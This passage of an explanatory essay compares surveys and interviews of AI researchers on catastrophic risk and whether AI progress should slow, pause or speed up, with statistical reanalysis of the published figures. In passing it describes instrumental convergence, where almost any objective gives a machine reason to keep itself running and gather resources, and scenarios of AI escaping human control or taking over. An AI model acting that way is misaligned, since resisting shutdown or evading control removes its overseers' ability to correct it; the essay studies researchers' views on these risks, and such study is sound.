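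Conitzer and Russell also explain why many of their colleagues avoid this subject. AI went through several "winters", when its promises failed and other computer scientists grew sceptical of the field. Researchers learned to be cautious about the future and left speculation to philosophers such as Nick Bostrom. A separate community formed around immediate harms such as unfair discrimination, and some of its members suspect that companies talk about extinction to make their products seem important and to distract from damage they are already doing. Conitzer and Russell reply that it is reasonable to doubt whether companies benefit from a story in which their technology ends humanity. Respondents who had learned the old caution would be reluctant to halt research over a machine that doesn't exist yet, whatever they thought of the King Midas argument.

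In the chapter, the two chairs do not ask for a halt either, although they write that the field lacks the technical and regulatory mechanisms to deal with the risks. They call for continuous oversight, clearer responsibility and cooperation between those who study present harms and those who study future ones. Among their respondents, 55.63% thought that the two communities should coordinate more effectively, and 76.25% favoured joint conferences.

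## How other surveys worded the question and what they found

Survey teams other than AI Impacts and AAAI have asked when people should build AGI, whether companies should develop AI as quickly as possible, whether frontier AI development should slow down, and whether a company should pause when it finds that a model is dangerous. Support for restraint varies widely between these surveys, partly because the teams asked different questions and recruited very different people.

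### When researchers think people should build AGI

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, published in February 2025, reports Severin Field's survey of 111 people who work on AI. Field emailed 1,090 people, and about 10% replied. Most of those emailed had papers at the NeurIPS conference, but the list also included around 100 doctoral students and about 20 of Field's LinkedIn contacts. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge ERA:AI fellowship, the summer programme in which Field carried out the survey.

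Field asked: "Which best describes your position on when we should build AGI?" Respondents could choose one of four answers:

- never
- "eventually, but not soon"
- soon, but below the greatest possible speed
- as fast as possible, an option that Field worded as developing "more powerful and more general systems"

For this survey, AGI meant AI that is "better at STEM research than the best human scientists" (STEM is science, technology, engineering and mathematics). That is a higher standard than matching people at most intellectual tasks.

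Most of the safety researchers chose "eventually, but not soon". Industry staff were more divided. Field writes that "36" of them preferred rapid development, which must mean 36%, because the published occupation shares fit 57 academics, 14 industry staff, 8 safety researchers and 7 others. That would be only five people, and if the 14 were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from 13% to 65%. The academics did not agree on a date either, and Field found little consensus within or between the groups.

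Researchers who answer "Eventually, but not soon" are saying when they want AGI, and we can infer how fast they want progress to be only if we also know when they expect AGI. A researcher who expects it in 2065 at the present rate and one who expects it in 2029 could both choose this answer, but the first would get what she wants if nothing changed, while the second would need companies to slow down drastically.

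The three groups did have different expectations. Field asked them to rate their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and these are the average ratings for five of them:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
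| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

The safety researchers tended to think existing methods could lead to AGI, so when they chose "not soon" they were probably asking for a slowdown. An academic who doubts those methods could give the same answer and be content with the current pace. Academics and industry staff rated most statements similarly. Industry staff were the most inclined to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the least inclined to call safety work a waste of time.

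The option for the fastest development is about "more powerful and more general systems", which need not be AGI, while the other three are about when to build AGI. A researcher who thinks AGI is impossible but wants better medical software quickly could reasonably choose the fastest option.

### Familiarity with safety ideas

Field also asked respondents how well they knew some ideas from AI safety research. One was instrumental convergence, the idea in the AAAI report that almost any objective gives a machine reason to keep itself running and gather resources. Sixty-three percent of respondents had never heard of it or had only heard the name, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. The paper's abstract wrongly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it at all.

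Respondents who knew less about AI safety ideas tended to be less worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people), 15% agreed that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Respondents who wanted AGI earlier also tended to agree more with that statement. Those who wanted AGI soon gave it an average rating of 3.4, compared with 1.8 among those who never wanted AGI.

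Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk may come from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it, but the evidence for this is weak. Respondents who knew about instrumental convergence were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated, with a correlation of −0.23 on a scale from −1 to 1. The two answers therefore share about 5% of their variation (the square of the correlation).

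Even this small correlation could come mostly from the safety researchers, who know the vocabulary from their work. A group that makes up a share p of a sample, and differs from everyone else by d₁ standard deviations on one answer and d₂ on another, contributes p(1 − p) × d₁ × d₂ to the correlation. The safety researchers' averages in the table are consistent with a group of seven people, or about 8% of the 86 who gave their occupation. They were about 1.5 standard deviations less likely than academics and industry staff to call the risks overstated. If they were also 1.5 standard deviations more familiar with instrumental convergence, which is a guess, they would contribute about −0.17 of the −0.23. The correlation among the other respondents would then be close to zero.

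Concern could also lead to the reading, since people who are already worried about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. Field tested the effect of reading by randomly assigning each participant one of four short texts. Three warned about advanced technology, including one by Stuart Russell on AI, and the fourth was an ordinary Wired article that didn't mention AGI. Participants became slightly more concerned, but not enough for Field to conclude that the texts had any effect. A few minutes of reading may be too little to change a professional opinion.

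### Developing AI "as quickly as possible"

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these surveys, which comes from University College London. The team invited 99,516 authors, chosen at random from those who had posted AI papers on the preprint site arXiv between January 2020 and February 2024. The survey ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024, and the team did not pay participants.

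O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, but this counts everyone who started the survey. About 5.3% of those invited completed it, and the final analysis covers 4,260 people, or 4.3% of those invited. Of these, 77% worked at universities or research organisations. The team defines AI researchers more broadly than AI Impacts does, including people who apply AI in other sciences and social scientists who study AI.

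Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) found that four in ten respondents said AI should not be developed as quickly as possible, while 29% said it should. With a sample this large, chance can't explain the 11-point gap. But the four in ten do not necessarily all want AI development to slow down, and they probably include people who would have chosen "current speed" in the AI Impacts survey.

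The London survey's results are compatible with those of AI Impacts, though they seem to favour restraint more. In October 2023, 15.6% of AI Impacts' respondents wanted much faster progress, and 38.4% wanted progress to be at least somewhat faster. In the London survey, 29% supported going as quickly as possible. That figure is between the other two, which makes sense if some but not all of those who wanted somewhat faster progress would also support going as quickly as possible.

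Most respondents who opposed developing AI as quickly as possible did not think it had more risks than benefits. Tech Brew reports that only 9% of all respondents held that view, so even if every one of them opposed maximum speed, they made up at most a quarter of the opponents. In a survey of 2,352 AI scientists that O'Donovan and colleagues discuss, Bao and colleagues found that 41% saw both high risks and high benefits in AI. Someone with that view could want AI developed but have reason not to rush it.

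Respondents who considered AGI inevitable were more likely to favour fast development. About half of the sample (51%) thought AI research would inevitably lead to AGI, and 24% disagreed. The team's full report, *Visions, values, voices* (2025), lists a "sense of technological inevitability" among its main findings. Researchers who think nobody can prevent AGI may see little point in delaying it, but they could also want more time to prepare.

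### The Cybernews survey of October 2026

Cybernews, an online publication, surveyed 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. All had written or contributed to peer-reviewed articles or preprints on AI or machine learning. According to *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, an article on the Romanian technology site Playtech, 39.2% wanted to slow the development of frontier AI, 15.7% wanted to suspend it temporarily and 25.5% wanted to keep the current pace.

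These percentages are consistent with 102 answers, with 40 people favoring slowing, 16 a pause and 26 the current pace. Playtech does not report how the other 20 answered. Some may have wanted faster development or a permanent stop, and others may have been unsure.

Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of respondents favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The combined figure is 54.9%, but most of these people chose slowing rather than stopping. A journalist could just as accurately write that 65% wanted development to continue, either at the current pace or more slowly.

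If Cybernews had drawn its respondents at random, the margin of error on the 54.9% would be almost 10 points. The true share could be from 45% to 65%, so the result would not establish a majority. The lead of restraint over acceleration is more certain. Even if all 20 remaining respondents wanted faster development, restraint would lead by 35 points, more than four times the standard error of that lead.

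These calculations account only for chance, and how Cybernews found its participants matters more. Playtech does not report how many researchers received an invitation or where Cybernews got their names. Because Cybernews covers digital threats, it may reach people who already think about them, and researchers who enjoy talking to journalists may be unusual in other ways. The survey shows that among people who publish AI research in Europe, Asia and North America, some support slowing AI progress and some support a pause, but it can't show what share of the field they make up.

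Support for restraint was 21 points higher in the Cybernews survey than in AI Impacts' survey of December 2024, in which 34% of respondents wanted slower progress. The gap is too large to be due to chance, but it has several possible causes. Cybernews asked about frontier AI, which most researchers don't build, while AI Impacts asked about progress in the whole field. A researcher who works on crop diseases might want the largest companies to slow down but her own subject to speed up, and only Cybernews gave her a way to say she wanted the companies to slow down. Cybernews also offered a temporary pause as an answer.

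Opinions may have changed as well. The survey followed a period of public warnings from current and former employees of AI companies. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* mentions the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who spoke of fears that humanity could disappear before the end of the decade. Respondents also thought that the technology had advanced far, with 22.3% saying that AGI already existed. To separate a change of opinion from a change of sample, someone would have to ask the AI Impacts question again.

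As in the London survey, many supporters of restraint were not pessimistic about AI's effects. Playtech reports that 30 respondents (29.1%) expected AI to have a negative effect on humanity in the long run. Since 56 wanted to slow or pause frontier development, at least 26 of those 56 did not. They may have been thinking of misuse by people, such as cyberattacks and disinformation, which 37.9% of all respondents considered the greatest risk of the next ten years.

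### Pausing when a model proves dangerous

A pause can also depend on an event. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked 92 experts what companies trying to build AGI should do, and 51 replied. The survey ran from 26 April to 8 May 2023, about a month after the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a six-month pause, and it predates most of the models that would concern respondents today.

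Schuett's team, at the Centre for the Governance of AI, chose the experts for their knowledge of AGI safety and governance. About half worked at companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The respondents included AI researchers such as Stuart Russell, but also people from other fields, such as Noah Feldman, a law professor at Harvard. The response rate was 55%, far higher than in the larger surveys, although Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that their list probably favoured people they already knew.

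Respondents rated 50 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The statement that companies "should pause the development process if sufficiently dangerous capabilities are detected" received an average rating of 1.6.

The average sets a minimum for the share who agreed. For a given share, the average is highest if everyone who agreed did so strongly, scoring 2, and everyone else was neutral, scoring 0. The average is then twice the share. An average of 1.6 could be 1.55 before rounding, so at least 78% of those who gave an opinion agreed. The true share was probably higher, because some people will have agreed only somewhat.

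But these respondents agreed with almost all the statements. The average across all 50 was 1.39, and Schuett and colleagues suspect that the statements' abstract wording contributed to this. The statement on pausing, for example, leaves each reader to decide which capabilities are "sufficiently dangerous", so even a person who thinks that no current or planned model could meet that standard can agree. It also doesn't specify how long the pause should last or who should decide when it can end.

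Staff at AI companies supported pausing less than other respondents did, averaging 1.4 compared with 1.9, although they agreed more with the survey's statements overall. Their average across all statements was 1.54, compared with 1.16 for academics and 1.36 for people from civil society. They may have worried about falling behind competitors, or known how hard it is to judge whether a model is dangerous. The difference on pausing could also be due to chance, since the sample included only 25 company employees and the difference was not statistically significant.

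### Does a specific danger increase support?

The table groups the surveys by type of question.

| Type of question | Survey | What it covered | Answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate | AI Impacts, October 2023 | Best rate of global AI progress over five years | 675 | 34.7% slower, 26.9% current, 38.4% faster |
| Rate | AI Impacts, December 2024 | The same | At most 1,580 | 34% slower, 29% current, 34% faster |
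| Rate | O’Donovan and colleagues, June to July 2024 | Developing AI as quickly as possible | Up to 4,260 | About 40% against, 29% in favour |
| Rate, with a pause as one answer | Cybernews, October 2026 | Pace of frontier AI | About 102 | 39.2% slow, 15.7% pause, 25.5% current |
| Halt | AAAI, published March 2025 | Halting AGI research until people can fully control AGI | Fewer than 475 | 70% opposed |
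| Conditional pause | Schuett and colleagues, April to May 2023 | Pausing if a company finds sufficiently dangerous capabilities | Up to 51 | Average of 1.6 on a scale from −2 to 2 |
| Desired date | Field, published February 2025 | When to build AGI | Up to 111 | Little consensus; most safety researchers chose "eventually, but not soon" |

At most 30% of AAAI's respondents supported a halt, while at least 78% of the experts in the 2023 survey supported pausing a dangerous model. Tying a stop to a specific danger may explain some of this gap of at least 48 points, but the two surveys also polled different groups.

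This conclusion is unsafe because the two surveys sampled different groups. AAAI reached mostly academics from across the whole field, while Schuett and colleagues selected people who work on the safety and governance of AGI. This difference can matter a lot, since safety researchers and academics in Field's results were 1.7 points apart, on a five-point scale, on whether catastrophic risks are overstated. The selected experts might have supported the halt in AAAI's question more than AAAI's respondents did. Company researchers also made up about half of the 2023 expert sample, while AI Impacts thinks its own sample probably contains too few people from frontier companies, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

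The proposals also differ in scope and timing. A company that finds a dangerous capability would pause its own development, but other companies could continue. A halt to AGI research would apply to everyone, including universities, before anyone had found such a capability.

Comparing answers from the same people is a fairer test. Schuett and colleagues also asked whether companies should increase the computing power for their largest training runs only gradually, which would restrain development without waiting for a sign of danger. This averaged 1.2. A third statement, that companies should not release models much more capable than any existing ones, averaged 0.6 and drew the most disagreement of any statement (16.2%). The pause for dangerous capabilities scored 0.4 points higher than gradual growth and a full point higher than avoiding big jumps in capability.

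This is some evidence that experts prefer restraint when it responds to a danger that someone has actually found. The comparison doesn't isolate that effect, because the statements differ in other ways. In one, companies would stop development, in another they would increase computing power gradually, and in the third they would withhold finished models from the public. The word "sufficiently" makes the conditional pause easier to accept, but requiring a complete stop should make it harder. The statement on capability jumps was also optional, and its percentages suggest that only 37 people answered it.

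Marta, the invented researcher from the first section, could give answers that look contradictory across these surveys. She could tell Cybernews that frontier AI should be slowed, tell the London team that AI should not be developed as quickly as possible, and choose "eventually, but not soon" in Field's survey. She could also agree that a company should pause if its own tests show that a model can help someone make a biological weapon. She would count as a supporter of restraint in every survey except AAAI's, where she would oppose the halt.

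A survey team could measure how naming a specific danger affects answers by showing each version of a question to a random half of the same sample. One version would describe a pause of fixed length, and the other would describe a pause of the same length, covering the same companies, that starts only if independent testers find a named capability. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference, the team would need about 390 answers to each version, or 780 in total, which is slightly more than the 675 people who answered AI Impacts' pace question in 2023.

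## How far concern about catastrophe goes with a wish for slower progress

Many AI researchers think AI could end in catastrophe and still don't want it to advance more slowly. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, at least 23% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a chance of 5% or more and preferred the current speed of progress or a faster one. That minimum follows from the published totals alone, and the true share is probably higher. If the threshold is a 10% chance instead of 5%, the minimum falls to 3%.

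### How likely researchers think a catastrophe is

In one of its two questions about catastrophe, AI Impacts asks all participants to suppose that HLMI (machines that outdo people at every task) will exist at some point, and to say what its long-run effect on humanity would be. Participants divide 100% among five outcomes, from "extremely good", such as rapid growth in human flourishing, to "extremely bad", such as human extinction. In October 2023, 2,704 people answered. Grace and colleagues report a median probability of 5% for an extremely bad outcome and a mean of 9%. Of those who answered, 58% put the chance at 5% or more, and 38% put it at 10% or more.

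Nevertheless, 68% of participants thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. They make up about 33% of all participants (48% of 68%), so most of the 58% who saw that much risk still thought good outcomes more likely. Of the pessimists, 59% gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance. AI Impacts concluded that high hopes and dire concerns usually occur together.

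Participants also received one of three questions about extinction. The first, and most common, asked how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% among the 1,321 people who answered this question, but a mean of 16.2%, because a minority gave very high numbers. The second question asked about the same disaster, but only cases caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. The third was a variant of the first. The share who gave at least 10% was 47% for the first question, 51% for the second and 41% for the third.

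Extinction from losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general, since it is one form of it, yet more respondents gave it a probability of 10% or above (51% against 47%). Different people answered the two versions of the question, and the gap is only 1.7 times its standard error, so it may be chance. A disaster may also seem more likely once someone has described how it would happen. Both could easily play a part, and a difference of a few points between such figures means little.

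In December 2024, AI Impacts asked researchers the three extinction questions again. Portfolio reports that of the 1,489 people who answered one of them, 51% gave a probability of at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%. The median answer to the general version rose from 5% to 10%.

This 51% comes from the questions about extinction, whereas the 38% from 2023 comes from the question that divides 100% among five outcomes, so the 13-point gap is not a reliable measure of how much concern grew in those 14 months. Respondents to the five-outcome question had to leave room for four other possibilities, which may be why they gave lower numbers, even though they were told to take HLMI for granted. Pooling the three extinction questions from 2023, with each weighted by its number of answers, gives a fairer comparison. About 46.5% of respondents then gave at least 10%, so the rise to 51% is between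 four and five points. That is 2.8 standard errors, provided that AI Impacts used the three versions in similar proportions both times.

O'Donovan and colleagues argue that asking experts for a probability of extinction hides their uncertainty and excludes other ideas of what is risky. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* made a related complaint, that this framing promotes the idea of AI as an existential threat. The five-outcome question is less open to that complaint because it gives extremely good outcomes the same prominence as extremely bad ones. Even so, 58% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. However, Grace and colleagues cite a 2019 survey of machine learning authors in which the median for an extremely bad outcome was 2%, so no more than about half of that sample can have given 5% or more.

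### The smallest possible overlap

Of the 2023 respondents, 58% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. On pace, 35% wanted slower progress and 65% wanted the current speed or faster.

Even if all 35 who wanted slower progress were among the 58 who saw at least a 5% risk, 23 of the 58 would remain who did not want a slowdown. So at least 23 of the 58 risk-concerned researchers (about 40%) preferred the current speed or a faster one.

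At the 10% threshold, the minimum overlap is 38 + 65 − 100 = 3%, since the 35% who wanted slower progress could include nearly all of the 38%. For 2024 it is 51 + 63 − 100 = 14%. The table also gives the overlap expected if views on risk and pace were unrelated, which is the product of the two shares.

| Survey and answer on risk | Share who gave it | Current speed or faster | Smallest overlap | Overlap if unrelated |
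|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, extremely bad outcome, at least 5% | 58% | 65% | 23% | 38% |
| 2023, extremely bad outcome, at least 10% | 38% | 65% | 3% | 25% |
| 2023, extinction or similar, at least 10% | 47% | 65% | 12% | 30% |
| 2024, extinction or similar, at least 10% | 51% | 63% | 14% | 32% |
| 2024, extinction or similar, at least 25% | 26% | 63% | 0% | 16% |

The two rows for extinction at the 10% threshold are the ones to compare across years, because they use the same kind of question. Their guaranteed overlap hardly changed, going from 12% to 14%.

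All these minimums carry some sampling error. In 2023, the margin of error on the 65% was about 3.6 points either way. The 23% could be anywhere from about 20% to 27%, and the 3% could be zero. The margin in 2024 was nearly five points if about 384 people answered the pace question, but that number is a guess.

The minimum also assumes that nobody who put the risk below 5% wanted slower progress, which is unlikely. People can want a slowdown because they worry about unemployment or fake videos, without expecting anything like extinction. If a share *s* of the 42 less concerned researchers wanted slower progress, the overlap would be 23 + 42*s*. That gives about 31% if a fifth of them did, and the 38% in the table if 35% did, the same share as in the whole sample.

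Researchers who see more risk are probably at least somewhat more likely to want slower progress. If so, between 23% and 38% of respondents both met the 5% risk threshold and wanted slower progress, while between two-fifths and two-thirds of those who met the threshold did not want it. At the 10% threshold, the range for respondents in both groups is wider, from 3% to 25%.

The results at the two thresholds differ because 20% of participants put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more but below 10%. Whether these participants see a grave risk is partly a matter of judgement. Engineers would never open a bridge with a 5% chance of collapsing. But nobody can measure the chance of an AI catastrophe, and a researcher who writes "5%" may mean little more than that it's unlikely but possible.

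### What the individual answers could settle

Measuring the overlap would require matching each person's answer on risk with their answer on pace. This should be possible for the 2023 survey. Every participant received the five-outcome question and about 97% answered it, so roughly 657 of the 675 people who answered the pace question probably answered both. About 380 of them would have given an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, which is enough to estimate the share of this group who wanted slower progress to within about five percentage points.

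Grace and colleagues report the answers on risk and on pace separately in their main results. The figure for optimists who saw at least a 5% risk relates risk to optimism, not to pace. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the individual responses to the AI Impacts surveys, but studied when researchers expect AI to reach various milestones. Cybernews also asked one group of researchers about both subjects in October 2026, and Playtech also gives the totals separately.

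In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, researchers who thought AGI inevitable were more likely than those who did not to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% against 1%), and also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. This is an indirect hint that concern about catastrophe does not strongly turn researchers against speed, but the two findings may describe different people. Only 5% of those who thought AGI inevitable named such a worry, so the other 95% could account for all of the group's extra enthusiasm for speed.

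### Wanting more safety research, but not less progress

Support for safety research is much more common than support for a slowdown. AI Impacts defined safety research as research that aims mainly to reduce the risks of AI systems, rather than to improve their capabilities. It asked participants how much society should prioritise this research compared with now. In 2016, 49% said more or much more. The share reached 68% in 2022, 70% in 2023 and, according to Portfolio, 72% in 2024. About a third of participants in 2022 and 2023 chose "much more".

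In 2023, 70% of respondents wanted safety research to have a higher priority and 65% wanted progress at the current speed or faster, so at least 35% (70 + 65 − 100) must have wanted both. The 2024 figures give the same minimum. So at least about half of those who wanted more safety research did not want slower progress.

AI Impacts also asked separately about the importance and urgency of a danger. It summarised Stuart Russell's argument that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want", and asked respondents whether this was an important problem. In 2023, 41% called it very important and another 13% placed it among the most important problems in the field. 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI, but respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today. Someone who thinks there is still time to solve a problem can take it very seriously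 without seeing a need to slow the field over the next five years, the period in the pace question.

Researchers worry more about harms from people's use of AI than about AI that escapes control. AI Impacts asked them how much concern each of 11 scenarios deserves over the next thirty years. In 2023, 86% thought the spread of false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 79% thought so of the manipulation of public opinion. The figure was 73% for both dangerous groups making powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, and authoritarian rulers controlling their populations. In 2024, false information again ranked highest, at 83%, while the two scenarios about powerful AI with the wrong goals were at 46% and 43%.

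Grace and colleagues point out that a respondent may be concerned about a scenario because it is likely, because it would be disastrous, or both. These numbers therefore don't rank the scenarios by how bad they would be. Deepfakes already exist, for example, so a researcher can be almost certain of the harm and still think an AI takeover would be far worse.

Many researchers also thought that people's concerns about future AI risks come largely from misunderstandings of AI research. Of the 671 participants AI Impacts asked about this in 2023, 44% said the concerns were due to such misunderstandings "to a large extent" and 11% said "almost entirely". The total of 55% was slightly lower than the 59% of 2022. Only 17% said "not much" or "hardly at all".

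At least 13% of respondents must have both held this view and given an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, as 58% did overall. The two answers can be consistent, because the question did not specify whose concerns it meant. Grace and colleagues suggest that the answers may reflect a belief that the general public misunderstands AI. A researcher might think that most people fear conscious robots from films, while being concerned about a different danger herself.

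### What worries researchers most

In the London survey of summer 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They sorted the 3,718 answers by hand into about 50 categories, with up to three for each answer. Only 3.4% of the answers, or about 126, mentioned existential risk, which the team defined as advanced AI causing catastrophic or irreversible harm. Malicious use was the most common worry at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and job losses (7.1%).

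Some related categories could reasonably count as fears of catastrophe too. Alignment and control accounted for 4.0% of answers, advanced or sentient AI for 2.0%, unspecified fears about safety for 1.6% and human disempowerment for 1.0%. Together with existential risk, these come to 12%, or less if some answers fell into more than one category. Even by this broader count, the great majority of researchers had a different main worry.

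Karanam, a member of the London team, answered the title question of *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* with "Our survey suggests not". That goes too far, because the team asked each researcher for only one worry. A researcher who gives extinction a 10% chance but thinks about misinformation every day could well have named misinformation. Portfolio makes the same point, and adds that the London team's result does not refute those of AI Impacts because its sample and method were different. In both surveys, false information ranked above misaligned AI among researchers' worries.

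The London respondents were also positive overall, and 87% thought that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks. Their answers predate some important advances. Tech Brew noted that the team collected them before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering.

Very few people in the London survey named the pace of AI as their main worry. About 1.6% of answers (some 60) concerned the speed of development, and 1.0% (fewer than 40) expressed a fear that progress might stall.

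## Reasons researchers give for keeping the pace, speeding up or slowing down

Many of the researchers who see a real chance of catastrophe still don't want slower progress, and AI Impacts' published totals don't explain why. Interviews with researchers and essays by people who have publicly argued for or against slowing provide better evidence of the reasons. These sources cover the main arguments well, but they can't show how many researchers accept each one.

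### What 25 researchers said in interviews

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on interviews with 25 researchers, held in August and September 2025, about the possibility that AI systems will take over AI research. Each generation of systems could then help to design a better one, faster than the last, and capabilities could grow explosively. Severin Field had earlier run the survey on when people should build AGI.

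The team invited 182 people, and about 14% took part. It found seven participants through papers on subjects such as "recursive self-improvement", eight through conference workshops, and ten through recommendations and its own contacts. Seven participants worked at frontier companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and five worked at other firms or nonprofits. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Field alone identified the themes in the transcripts, and the team used Claude, Anthropic's language model, to sort participants by their position on the main questions.

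Twenty of the 25 researchers in Field and colleagues' study named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The share in the whole field is probably lower, because the study looked for people who had already thought about the subject. Field and colleagues wanted a range of reasons and made no claim about consensus.

The most common worries were about speed. In 18 interviews, participants thought automated research would amplify every other danger from AI. One nonprofit researcher said, "It just speeds up other threat models". In 17 interviews, participants feared that AI would advance faster than people could understand, regulate or control it.

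But participants were divided on red lines, meaning limits that should trigger a big response from companies or governments when someone crosses them, and even supporters expected difficulties. The interviewers asked about these red lines, and in some interviews about a treaty to stop AI systems from copying or improving themselves autonomously, but they did not ask the general question about pace.

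Red lines are difficult to define. A forecasting researcher pointed out that the more concrete a red line is, the less it has to do with the danger people fear. For example, a company could stay below a certain benchmark score and still automate most of its research. A researcher at a frontier company called verification "a nightmare", and some participants thought that enforcement would require authoritarian control or unjustifiable surveillance. A former company researcher said that limits could hold back beneficial work if set too early and would be useless if set too late. Another company researcher thought that automated AI research might turn out not to matter much, in which case a ban would have done harm without any benefit.

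The argument for red lines was that they are hard to dispute. A former company researcher compared a red line to "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". More sophisticated oversight would make fewer crude mistakes but would be harder for outsiders to check.

Almost all participants favoured some form of transparency, such as mandatory reports on how far companies have automated their research, but only five clearly preferred it to fixed thresholds. One practical reason for transparency is that companies may keep their best research systems for internal use. Half of the 20 participants who clearly addressed the question expected this. (The paper's abstract says 17 of 25, without explaining the difference.) If companies do this, outsiders won't be able to tell how fast the technology is advancing or whether a promised slowdown is happening.

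Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw obstacles that would require new ideas. Company staff said their leaders encouraged discussion of the risks. A doctoral student said academics who raise the subject risk looking like crackpots, and a professor described scepticism as part of academic culture. A former company researcher said people inside the companies had seen one argument after another for a coming slowdown turn out to be false. More sceptical participants replied that companies have reason to exaggerate because they depend on investors. Company staff also said "deep believers" tend to leave academia for the companies, so some of the difference in views may have existed before they joined.

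Field and colleagues cite two earlier interview studies, one with eight researchers and one with five. Both focused on forecasts and on what might hold automation back, so they add little evidence about whether researchers want a slower pace.

### What a slower pace could buy

Katja Grace of AI Impacts argued for taking a slowdown seriously in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022), though her own support for slowing was tentative. Writing three months before the pause letter of March 2023, she replied to objections she had heard over many months, mostly from people who already worried about extinction from AI. She found it odd that they would try to design a safe superintelligence but thought it hopelessly ambitious to persuade people not to build a dangerous one.

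Grace's main argument is that even a short delay to AGI would be valuable. Safety researchers get more done in seven years than in five. Relations between countries can improve in a year or two, which might make an agreement possible. Public opinion can also change quickly in response to evidence, as it did in February 2020 at the start of the pandemic. A short delay might therefore lead to a longer one. Grace also suspects that regulation and public distaste usually slow a technology by much more than a year or two.

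Another reason given for a pause is that institutions need time. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a blog post on the 2023 pause debate, describes a proposal to pause only until governments have set up a regulator, and to restrict chip exports only to countries that refuse to cooperate. Supporters of regulation argue that when it fails, it predictably prevents good things along with bad ones. They cite the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which since 1975 has overseen almost no new plants and no major accidents, unless the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island counts as major.

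Researchers could also use the time to find out how dangerous a system is. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the risks of advanced AI to a wide audience, analyses this possibility in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), although he argues for speed in many other circumstances. He imagines developers who have an AGI system but don't know how risky it is. They test it repeatedly, and the chance of failing each test equals the system's current risk of causing a catastrophe. A system with an 80% risk would fail four times out of five, so developers would soon learn to wait. Systems with 10% and 20% risks would both usually pass, so developers could hardly tell them apart. In this model, developers do better on average by using the results to decide when to launch than by fixing a date in advance. This benefit disappears if they would launch regardless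 of the results.

A common objection to slowing AI is that nobody can hold back a useful technology for long. Grace responds by listing technologies that people have restrained over safety or ethics, including human cloning, geoengineering and nuclear energy. One of her examples is a US ban on human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria, which lasted from the 1970s to the 2000s while about 500,000 people a year died of the infection worldwide. This example supports her claim that societies can restrain valuable technology for decades, but it also suggests how much harm unnecessary caution can do.

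This drawback worries people who fear that a pause would never end. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Barnett (2023) distinguishes moratoriums that authorities soon lifted, such as the one on recombinant DNA research in 1974, from those that became indefinite bans. He thinks an indefinite pause on AI would probably do more harm than good, and that campaigners make one more likely when they demand a pause without specifying its terms. Grace found the idea that research would never restart too wild to answer properly. Their disagreement matters less for a modest slowdown, because research would continue.

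### What a year's delay would cost

The most direct argument against slowing is that it would delay AI's benefits, and some people would die before receiving them. Bostrom notes that about 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes. He expects a superintelligence that shares human aims to find cures for most of these conditions. He therefore compares building it to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, rather than to Russian roulette.

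His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average, and that they would have about 1,400 if everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If the launch kills everyone with probability *x*, it raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which is true for any *x* below 97%. This does not make a 97% risk acceptable, because the calculation leaves out future generations, most people's dislike of gambling with their lives, and the option of waiting until the risk is lower.

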